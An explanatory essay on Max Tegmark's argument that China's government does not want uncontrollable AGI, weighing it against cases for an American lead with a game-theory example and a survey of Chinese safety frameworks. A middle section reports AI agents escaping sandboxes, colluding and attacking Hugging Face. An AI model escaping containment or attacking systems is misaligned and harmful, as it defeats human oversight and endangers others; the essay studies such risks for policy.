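# Max Tegmark's argument that China does not want uncontrollable AGI either

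## What Tegmark claims about China and AGI

A common objection to slowing down or regulating advanced AI in the United States is that Chinese companies will build it first if American companies hold back. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said at a panel at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "what about China" was the number one response to his arguments for slowing down, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Max Tegmark, who sat beside him, has been developing a reply for several years. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in charge of China and that an AI nobody can control would end its rule, so Beijing has its own reason to stop Chinese companies from building one. Tegmark concludes that the United States can impose binding safety rules on its companies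 without handing China a victory.

Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at MIT and the president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, and credits this definition to the AI researcher Shane Legg. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every cognitive task. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Tegmark expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because a machine that can do every cognitive job can also do AI research and so improve itself.

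### How the claim took shape

The best-known intervention by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of 22 March 2023, does not mention China. In it, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the state of the art, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to "include all key actors" but did not specify their countries. Nine days later, it addressed the worry about foreign competitors in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It answered that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable.

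Tegmark seems to have made the further point about Beijing on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode recorded a few hours before the letter came out. According to *Summary*, a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that building unsafe AI quickly "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". *Max Tegmark*, Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the episode, reports that he added that China also worries about losing control. A machine-made summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but it suggests that he had the idea early.

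The claim that China does not want uncontrollable AGI took longer to reach print. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an op-ed for TIME on 25 April, Tegmark wrote that "But China!" was the objection to the pause that he heard most loudly. He replied that six months would hardly flip the outcome of the geopolitical race, and that Americans should fear losing control to digital minds indifferent to people more than losing it to Chinese minds. He called the race "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" These arguments concern what happens to the winner, not what the Chinese government wants. The same is true of *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), which he gave on 24 October to a forum organised by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and which does not name China. "Even if we 'win' the global race" to uncontrollable systems,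 he told the senators, the country risks its social stability, its security and possibly the species.

In October 2024, Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the "entente strategy", a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI. He wrote that in the race that would follow, "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He proposed instead that the United States, China and other countries adopt AI safety standards "purely out of national self-interest". He wrote little about the Chinese leadership in particular, but discussed it a month later at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. "They like their power," he said of the Chinese government, and asked why it would let a Chinese company build AGI and so lose control, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). The same month,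 he told CNBC that "the U.S. doesn't need to convince China to not build AGI", in an interview that appears in Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act*.

On 20 November 2024, Tegmark wrote for Washington again but left out his argument that China does not want uncontrollable AGI either. He was responding to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he wrote that "an AGI race is a suicide race" and that the race with China was driven by a delusional hope of control. He based his whole case on the danger to the United States.

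Tegmark also focused on control in 2025. In an Epoch TV interview on 3 June, he said "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025). That year the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also issued its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. FLI counts 134,015 signatures. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said at the 2026 panel that he and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, backed a superintelligence statement together with Tegmark. Zeng and Xue have advised the Chinese government on AI, but their view is not necessarily official policy.

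Senator Bernie Sanders convened that panel on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Critics in Washington objected to the Chinese guests. Near the end, Tegmark discussed Beijing's motives again, more cautiously than he had in Lisbon. The US government "doesn't want to be overthrown, and I suspect the Chinese one doesn't either", he said in the Pekingnology transcript. He compared the two governments to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not trust each other but both knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide for the attacker. He said the incentives will align "once it becomes better known" in national security circles in both countries that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it.

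### The argument in order

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
2. Whoever builds it then loses power to it.
3. The governments of the United States and China both want to keep their power.
4. So each has a reason to stop its own companies from building AGI, whatever the other government does.

Tegmark puts most of his effort into the first premise. In *The Hopium Wars*, he writes that it doesn't matter when AGI comes, only that it comes before a solution to control. AI researchers have built thinking machines without understanding brains, just as engineers built flying machines long before they could build mechanical birds. Control has proved harder than many AI researchers expected. Most of what companies call alignment is training chatbots not to *say* bad things, which Tegmark likens to training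 a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, with language models that use memory, databases and other software, and in 2024 he judged research on controlling such hybrids to be extremely primitive.

Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe companies that say they have one but must hide it from competitors. A company that might lose the race would be better off if the winner could control its AGI, so it should want its rivals to have the plan. This is a decent argument against secrecy but weaker evidence that no plan exists, since companies keep many things secret against their own long-run interest.

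Tegmark bases the second premise on the point about self-improvement and on Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. This reasoning applies whether the builder is American or Chinese. But he has drawn the line between safe and unsafe systems in different places. In his statement to the senators, he called superintelligence uncontrollable "by definition" but left room for controllable general-purpose AI with abilities up to those of the brightest human minds. A year later he counted AGI itself as unsafe, because nobody knows how to control it. At the Sanders panel he spoke of superintelligence again. The difference matters for judging what Beijing would refuse, because a government could sincerely reject superintelligence and still pursue a human-level system that it expected to control.

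Tegmark gives the least support for the third premise, presumably because it looks obvious. He infers it from what governments generally want, and adds Elon Musk's story about alarming Chinese officials with the prospect of uncontrollable AGI.

The last clause of the fourth step, "whatever the other government does", distinguishes the argument from ordinary arms control, where each side gives something up because the other does. In the interview that Newsio carries, Tegmark said that "even if the U.S. didn't exist," Beijing would still have a reason not to build AGI, because it intends to stay in charge. If he is right, restraint can start without trust, inspections or a treaty. But a government that stops its own companies removes only one source of danger, and it still loses everything if somebody else builds uncontrollable AGI. Tegmark's policy therefore eventually requires an international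 agreement.

### Four policy steps

Tegmark starts with domestic law. Each country would write binding safety standards for its own AI industry to protect itself, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Americans would adopt theirs "not to appease China, but simply for their own purposes", Tegmark told Davies in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (2024), a Euronews interview from Lisbon. The standards would come in tiers, just as regulators leave hammers more or less alone and watch fentanyl closely.

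Anything that meets the standards can then go ahead at full speed. Tegmark calls this permitted class tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He includes self-driving cars and medical research. He also includes military AI because, he argues, commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons either. He believes tool AI can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI, so a country that forgoes AGI gives up little for now. His argument depends heavily on this belief. If tool AI fell well short of AGI in economic or military value, a country that forgoes AGI would give up much more than he allows.

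AGI fails the test for now, so its developers would have to wait, as drug companies wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tegmark wants approval to be based on numbers. The FDA asks drug companies to quantify benefits and side effects as percentages. He says regulators require jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001% (one in a million) per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. A company that wanted to release AGI would have to give and justify a comparable figure for its system.

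Nobody can do that at present. Tegmark told the Sanders panel that the risk of ending civilisation through unregulated AI was probably a lot higher than 20%. That is an overall probability, so it can't be properly compared with an hourly or yearly rate, but it is far above one in a million. The standard would therefore act as a ban until the science improves, and whoever improves it would stand to make large profits. Zeng argued at the panel that mathematically provable, 100% safe AI may be impossible, but the standard would only require the risk to stay below a numerical limit. Tegmark's wording in 2023 was stricter. He opposed licensing uncontrollable AI until "we can be absolutely certain" of the protocols that keep it in check.

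A rule that applied only to sales would also come too late if a system could escape during training. Tegmark therefore extends the standard to development, just as governments already regulate biological research that could start a pandemic. His 2023 statement includes some of the mechanisms for doing this. Auditors would examine a developer's safety and security plans before training begins, the developer would carry the burden of proof, and companies would have to register large training runs and large purchases of computing hardware.

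Cooperation between the two countries comes third in Tegmark's account. He writes in *The Hopium Wars* that once regulators had national rules for drugs and aircraft, they found it useful to exchange information with foreign colleagues and bring their rules closer together, partly because this made it easier for exporters to get approval abroad. He expects the same with AI.

In the last step of Tegmark's forecast, the United States and China have restrained their own companies and ask how to stop other countries, such as North Korea, from building AGI. According to Web Summit, he expects them to push the rest of the world to sign a moratorium under which nobody builds AGI "until the control problem has been solved". In the essay, he writes more bluntly of "jointly strong-arming" other countries, so that AI companies cannot move to places with weak or corrupt governments.

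### A modest claim and a strong one

Tegmark's remarks about Beijing contain the claim that the Chinese government does not want AGI it cannot control, and the much stronger claim that it will therefore not build AGI. He committed himself only to the first when he said "I suspect" at the Sanders panel, but he relied on something close to the second when he said that the United States need not convince China.

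The modest claim is hard to deny, but it is less useful than one might hope. The United States does not need it to justify restraining its own companies, because the first two premises and a wish to survive are enough for that. The objection about China then becomes more serious, because if Beijing builds uncontrollable AGI anyway, Americans lose along with everybody else. The Chinese government would hate this outcome, which gives negotiators something to work with but does not prevent it from happening.

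Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, rejected the strong claim in the CNBC article that Newsio carries. She said she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects Beijing to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do inside China. Tegmark could reply that censors can control the internet but not AGI. But Chinese policy depends on what China's leaders believe about that, whether or not they are right. If they expect to control AGI, their attachment to power gives them a reason to build it.

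Leaders who do believe in the danger might also race. An older South China Morning Post commentary, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, grants that a superintelligent AI would see the smartest humans the way humans see apes, but concludes that Beijing "must compete to win" because the Americans and others are in the same race.

Tegmark comes close to this in *The Hopium Wars*, where he writes that the West pursuing the entente strategy "virtually guarantees that China will too". This is compatible with the remark to CNBC, since a government may have a good reason not to race but race anyway out of fear or false hope. If so, Chinese restraint depends in part on American restraint. That supports his case for American safety standards, but it also means that the existence of the United States does make a difference.

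## Whether racing to AGI makes sense for either country

Whether a country should hold back regardless of what its rival does depends on what it can expect from racing. The best-known advocates of an American lead agree with Tegmark that uncontrolled AGI would be a disaster, but disagree with him about how likely a careful developer is to keep control and how bad it would be to come second to China.

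### The case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, credits the name to Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and adds that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei worries about what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI that works as intended, while Tegmark worries about AI that doesn't work as intended.

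Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling very capable AI at OpenAI, made a more urgent case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He argued that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027, according to Kannegieter (2024), who thinks the essay's assumptions need more scrutiny. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that authoritarians could use it to conquer the world. He also argued that staying ahead is safer, because rivals in a close race will abandon caution for fear that the other will get there first, so only a "healthy lead" gives democracies a margin for error.

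Aschenbrenner (2024) calls reliable control of much smarter AI "an unsolved technical problem", though a solvable one, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He shares Tegmark's worry about losing control but thinks it is less likely to happen. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the forecasts, Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner's plan for the US government to take over the leading laboratories works only if AI stays controllable. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI has since weakened the case for optimism about control.

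In January 2026, Amodei was still arguing that democracies must outpace autocracies yet avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called the democracies' lead in computing power substantial and said their main task was not to squander it. By July the company was more worried. It said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and asked for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

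### What Amodei now concedes

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and this could outrun developers' ability to understand and control it. The second was his alarm that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

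Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He says pacing does not mean halting training. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

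Amodei accepts a slowdown only as large as American companies' lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", a phrase that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slow down more, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead, which "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). In his view, those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they got through safely, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore asked Washington to block Chinese purchases of powerful chips and chipmaking machines, pursue smugglers, and restrict the remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing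 calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was not possible. But he now also wants legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees.

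This position is much closer to Tegmark's than the entente strategy was. Both Amodei and Tegmark want binding American rules before any agreement with China exists. They disagree about what a company should do if it has used up its lead and still cannot show that its next model is safe. Tegmark's standard requires the company to wait, while Amodei's limit means it can't slow down any further unless he also concludes that safe AI is out of reach.

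Shultz objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control. According to Shultz, Amodei would grant in a CBS News interview only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons: "Even the Chinese don't want that." Tegmark makes the same argument about uncontrollable AGI. It may well be easier to make about bioterrorism, since a government gains little from letting terrorists have biological weapons but could gain enormously from an AGI that it managed to control.

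### A worked example

A small game can show what each side has to believe. The example is original here, and its numbers are nobody's estimates.

Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one country builds AGI and keeps control of it, that country gains W and the other loses R. If the builder loses control, both countries lose L, which is 100. The chance that the winner keeps control is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do, since two racers will probably take less care. When both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected scores are then:

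- racing alone: p1 × W − (1 − p1) × L
- holding back while the rival races: −p1 × R − (1 − p1) × L
- racing against a racer: p2 × (W − R)/2 − (1 − p2) × L

In Case A, winning is worth little and control is unlikely. A country that races alone scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 100, or −67. In Case B, winning is worth more and losing is worse. In Case C, control is also very likely.

| Case | Race, rival holds | Hold, rival holds | Race, rival races | Hold, rival races |
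|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: W = R = 10, p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.2 | −67 | 0 | −80 | −73 |
| B: W = R = 50, p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.2 | −55 | 0 | −80 | −85 |
| C: W = R = 50, p1 = 0.95, p2 = 0.9 | 42.5 | 0 | −10 | −52.5 |

In Case A, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Tegmark describes this case when he says Beijing would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist.

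In Case C, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score −10, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions don't solve it, because a country gains just as much by racing when it trusts its rival to hold back as when it expects its rival to race. Many advocates of a lead seem to have something like Case C in mind. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which amounts to a high p1.

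In Case B, each country should do what it expects the other to do. Fear of the rival can start a race that neither country wants, and reassurance can prevent it. With these numbers, even weak reassurance is enough, because a country does better by holding back as long as it thinks its rival is more than about 8% likely to do the same. Tegmark's warning that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one fits Case B better than Case A.

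Racing against a country that holds back is the better choice only if p1 is greater than L/(W + L), which is about 91% when W is 10 and 67% when W is 50. When W and R are equal, racing against a country that is also racing is the better choice if R is greater than L × (p1 − p2)/p1, which is about 33 in Cases A and B. Whether to join a race therefore depends on how much *extra* danger the second racer adds. If it added none, joining would be the better choice for any positive R and any chance of control, however dangerous AGI was.

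Tegmark's argument, as he usually presents it, has a gap. "AGI is probably uncontrollable" is a good reason not to start a race, but the argument needs a further premise to show that a country should stay out of one already under way. If control were strictly impossible, a country whose rival raced would lose 100 whether or not it joined, so joining would neither help nor hurt it.

The game leaves out much of what real governments do, such as choosing how fast to go, watching each other and changing course. The two governments may also disagree about the odds, so that one believes it is in Case A and the other in Case C.

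Bauschard doubts there is a single prize to win. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and energy, and a lead on a benchmark might vanish with the next release. Drones also need minerals, components and trained people. He still accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If he is right about the prize, W and R are smaller than the advocates of a lead assume, which moves the game towards Case A. An AI powerful enough to make factories and minerals secondary would raise both again, but Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

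### How well developers control their systems

In 2026, AI developers had trouble controlling their strongest systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and joined in. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, although some thought the problem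 could be fixed.

This record is hard to reconcile with a 95% chance of controlling something more capable. "Safety measures keep failing, and internal incidents keep piling up," Anton Leicht says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a joint interview by Leicht and Singer (2026). But the record doesn't establish a figure as low as 30% either. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Each failure is evidence that control is poor now, but developers can also learn from it to improve control if they have time before the next model arrives.

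### Studying AGI in a closed laboratory

A country might try to avoid Tegmark's dilemma by building AGI without releasing it. Its researchers would keep the system in a closed laboratory and learn how to control it before using it. If this worked, the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage at little risk.

The events of 2026 count against the plan to keep AGI inside a secret laboratory, because the models that escaped were inside laboratories at the time. Asked about the Axios report, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Stricter containment would help, but it would also make the system less useful. AGI cannot win a war or run a factory without affecting anything outside its laboratory, and once its owners act on its advice or let it write their software, it affects the world through them. A government that feared its rival was close behind would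 also be under pressure to release the system early. The laboratory would also have to prevent leaks, and Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading AI companies were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

Still, the objection has some merit. Researchers can't learn to control powerful systems without some powerful systems to study, and Amodei's remark about bacteria is a fair criticism of stopping too early. Tegmark's comparison with dangerous biology leaves room for this, since governments do allow some work on pathogens in secure laboratories. It seems sensible to continue supervised experiments in small steps, with each system only somewhat more capable than those people already control. A race would make it difficult to proceed this slowly.

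### Lasting authoritarian rule

Tegmark treats loss of control as far worse than losing to China. Aschenbrenner's readers may reply that the two could be about equally bad. If China reached superintelligence first, it might be able to set up what *Summary of Situational Awareness* calls "a stable totalitarian world regime". Past dictatorships eventually fell to rebels, rivals or the dictator's death. A government with obedient superintelligence might not have to fear any of these.

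In the game, this objection means raising R to 100, the same as L. With everything else as in Case B, holding back while China races now scores −100, and joining the race scores −85. Whenever R equals L, joining is the better reply if the chance of control is above zero. Someone who thinks Chinese world rule would be as bad as human extinction therefore has a good reason to reject unconditional restraint.

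The objection is a much weaker justification for starting a race. If China holds back, racing still scores −55 and holding back scores 0, because R does not affect that comparison. The United States would do better to hold back as long as it thought China was more than about 21% likely to do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the odds of control, and would rise to about 79% if p1 were 0.6 and p2 were 0.5.

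It is also debatable whether losing control of AGI would be worse than a lasting tyranny. People might eventually overthrow even a very durable tyranny, whereas extinction is final. But losing control need not mean extinction, and permanent surveillance and terror might be worse than some milder ways of losing power to machines. Nobody has a reliable way to rank these outcomes. The authoritarian outcome, however, requires the Chinese government to keep control of its AGI, so anyone who fears it has to explain why Beijing would succeed at something American companies find so hard. Amodei addresses this by arguing that a Chinese lead would be bad whether or not Beijing kept control.

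### Using a lead to buy time

Amodei's most persuasive reason for a lead is that the leader can use it to work on safety. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A country with a rival close behind can't take that extra time. In the game's terms, a secure lead lets the leader build with the better odds of p1 even though somebody else is racing.

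This works only if the lead is long enough and the leader uses it. Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies are catching up suggests the lead may be shorter than a year or two. In that case, Amodei's limit would end the slowdown before the safety work was done. American companies also race each other. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, the risk remains almost as high, so a national lead does little good without rules that bind every company in the country.

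Efforts to lengthen the American lead can also make the race worse. In remarks reported by Stan, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American advantage over it. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

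*Against Aschenbrenner* extends this to the way people talk about the race, arguing that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also induces others to race to superintelligence. The size of these effects is hard to judge, since Chinese companies would surely pursue powerful AI for commercial reasons anyway.

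A lead still has value. A country that is ahead can adopt Tegmark's safety standards with less fear than one that is behind, and export controls that slow a rival may give both countries more time. But the controls are harder to defend if they convince the rival that it has to hurry. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* adds that a catastrophic failure of control would affect members and non-members of the coalition alike, so the coalition needs Chinese developers to be careful too, however far behind they are. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, leaves open whether China will gain ground while American companies slow down or will face similar trade-offs around safety. If Chinese companies run into the same failures and take them seriously, an American slowdown could last longer than Amodei's limit suggests.

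## What Beijing has said and done about losing control of AI

How seriously Chinese companies take such failures depends partly on how seriously their government takes them. Tegmark's own evidence about the government is a story he says he heard from Elon Musk, who told Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that if China built AGI, the superintelligence would run the country instead of the Communist Party. In the CNBC interview that Newsio carries, Tegmark said that the officials reacted strongly, that some had never considered the possibility, and that China came out with "their first AI regulations" less than a month later.

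### Musk's warning and the 2023 rules

By Musk's own account, the meetings took place later. In a live talk on Twitter on 12 July 2023, he said he had warned senior leaders on a recent trip to China. Butts dates the trip to three days at the end of May in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, published its final measures on generative AI the day after the talk, about six weeks after the trip.

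Six weeks is close enough to "less than a month" for a story told from memory, but the CAC had already published a draft of the measures on 11 April, about seven weeks before Musk arrived. His warning could have prompted the draft only if he had given it at an earlier meeting. China also had earlier AI rules. Those on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023.

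Musk may still have influenced the final text. But the CAC mostly softened the draft between April and July, and the final measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company building AGI internally could have ignored them, so the measures are weak evidence that Chinese officials were alarmed about superintelligence.

Musk thought his warning to the officials "resonated because no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". This is the same inference from self-interest that Tegmark makes, not a report of what any official said. Musk, whose company Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, also acknowledged "some vested interests in China", according to Edgerton, who covered the talk. The story deserves little weight, especially now that much better evidence exists.

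### Three safety frameworks

TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 and is available in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). In that version, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 added in the next version that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. TC260 also adopted a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

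The Chinese government drafted version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The framework says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages and developers should install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the document, and Sheehan and Singer note that the main driver of China's *binding* AI rules has so far been control over politically sensitive content.

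In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and recursively improve themselves. It called for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. In two years, TC260 had gone from saying it could not rule out a scenario to describing a trend it believed had begun. On the next page, however, it called for equal weight on development and safety and made promoting innovation the "first priority".

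None of the three frameworks is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare them to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a list of the standards it needed four months after version 1.0, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within another nine months. Regulators can also use a voluntary document informally. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls version 3.0 a yardstick for supervising companies in an interview that Huaqiaowang reposted as *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!").

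Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260's main audience is domestic, which makes it more likely that the drafters meant what they wrote about loss of control and were not just trying to impress foreigners. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China presented a different AI initiative. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks the English text of version 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western readers, but the two earlier versions also had official English translations.

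### Rules for agents

The CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much more autonomy than a chatbot. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Here the term covers problems such as an agent doing things its user never approved, which are much more ordinary than a machine seeking power.

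The authorities have commissioned a compulsory national standard on basic security requirements for agents, according to Meng (2026), *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the thoroughbred of AI"), a commentary in the *People's Daily*. Unlike the frameworks, the standard would bind companies if adopted. But it would apply to the *use* of agents, and Tegmark's argument is about whether a government will let anyone build AGI at all.

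### Xi Jinping and the Party press

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. This was part of the second of his four points, and the first was open, innovation-driven development. A speech by Xi carries more political authority than anything a standards committee writes, though it is not a law. Party commentators soon repeated the line about human control almost word for word.

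*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in an essay on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime. AI could threaten the regime while under human control, so this warning may not be about losing control of AI, though it resembles Tegmark's argument. Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a worry that might well lead a government to want stronger models of its own.

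The starkest official language appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

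The warning takes up one sentence of a long article and comes after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing asks for red lines that nobody may cross, but also for room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but people don't usually respond this way to something they expect to kill them soon.

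### Reasons to expect China to build AGI anyway

Kendra Schaefer predicts that China will try to dominate AGI while restricting its use at home, and she bases this on what happened with the internet. The Party got a modern internet and kept its hold on power, with heavy censorship and some of the world's largest internet companies. Many people in the West had expected it to have to choose between the two, and in 2000 Bill Clinton compared Chinese efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

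Chinese AI policy has followed the same pattern so far. The government bans ChatGPT, and Chinese chatbots decline to discuss sensitive political subjects. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), officials concentrate on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Having proved sceptics wrong about controlling the internet, China's leaders may expect to control AGI too, though it may be much harder.

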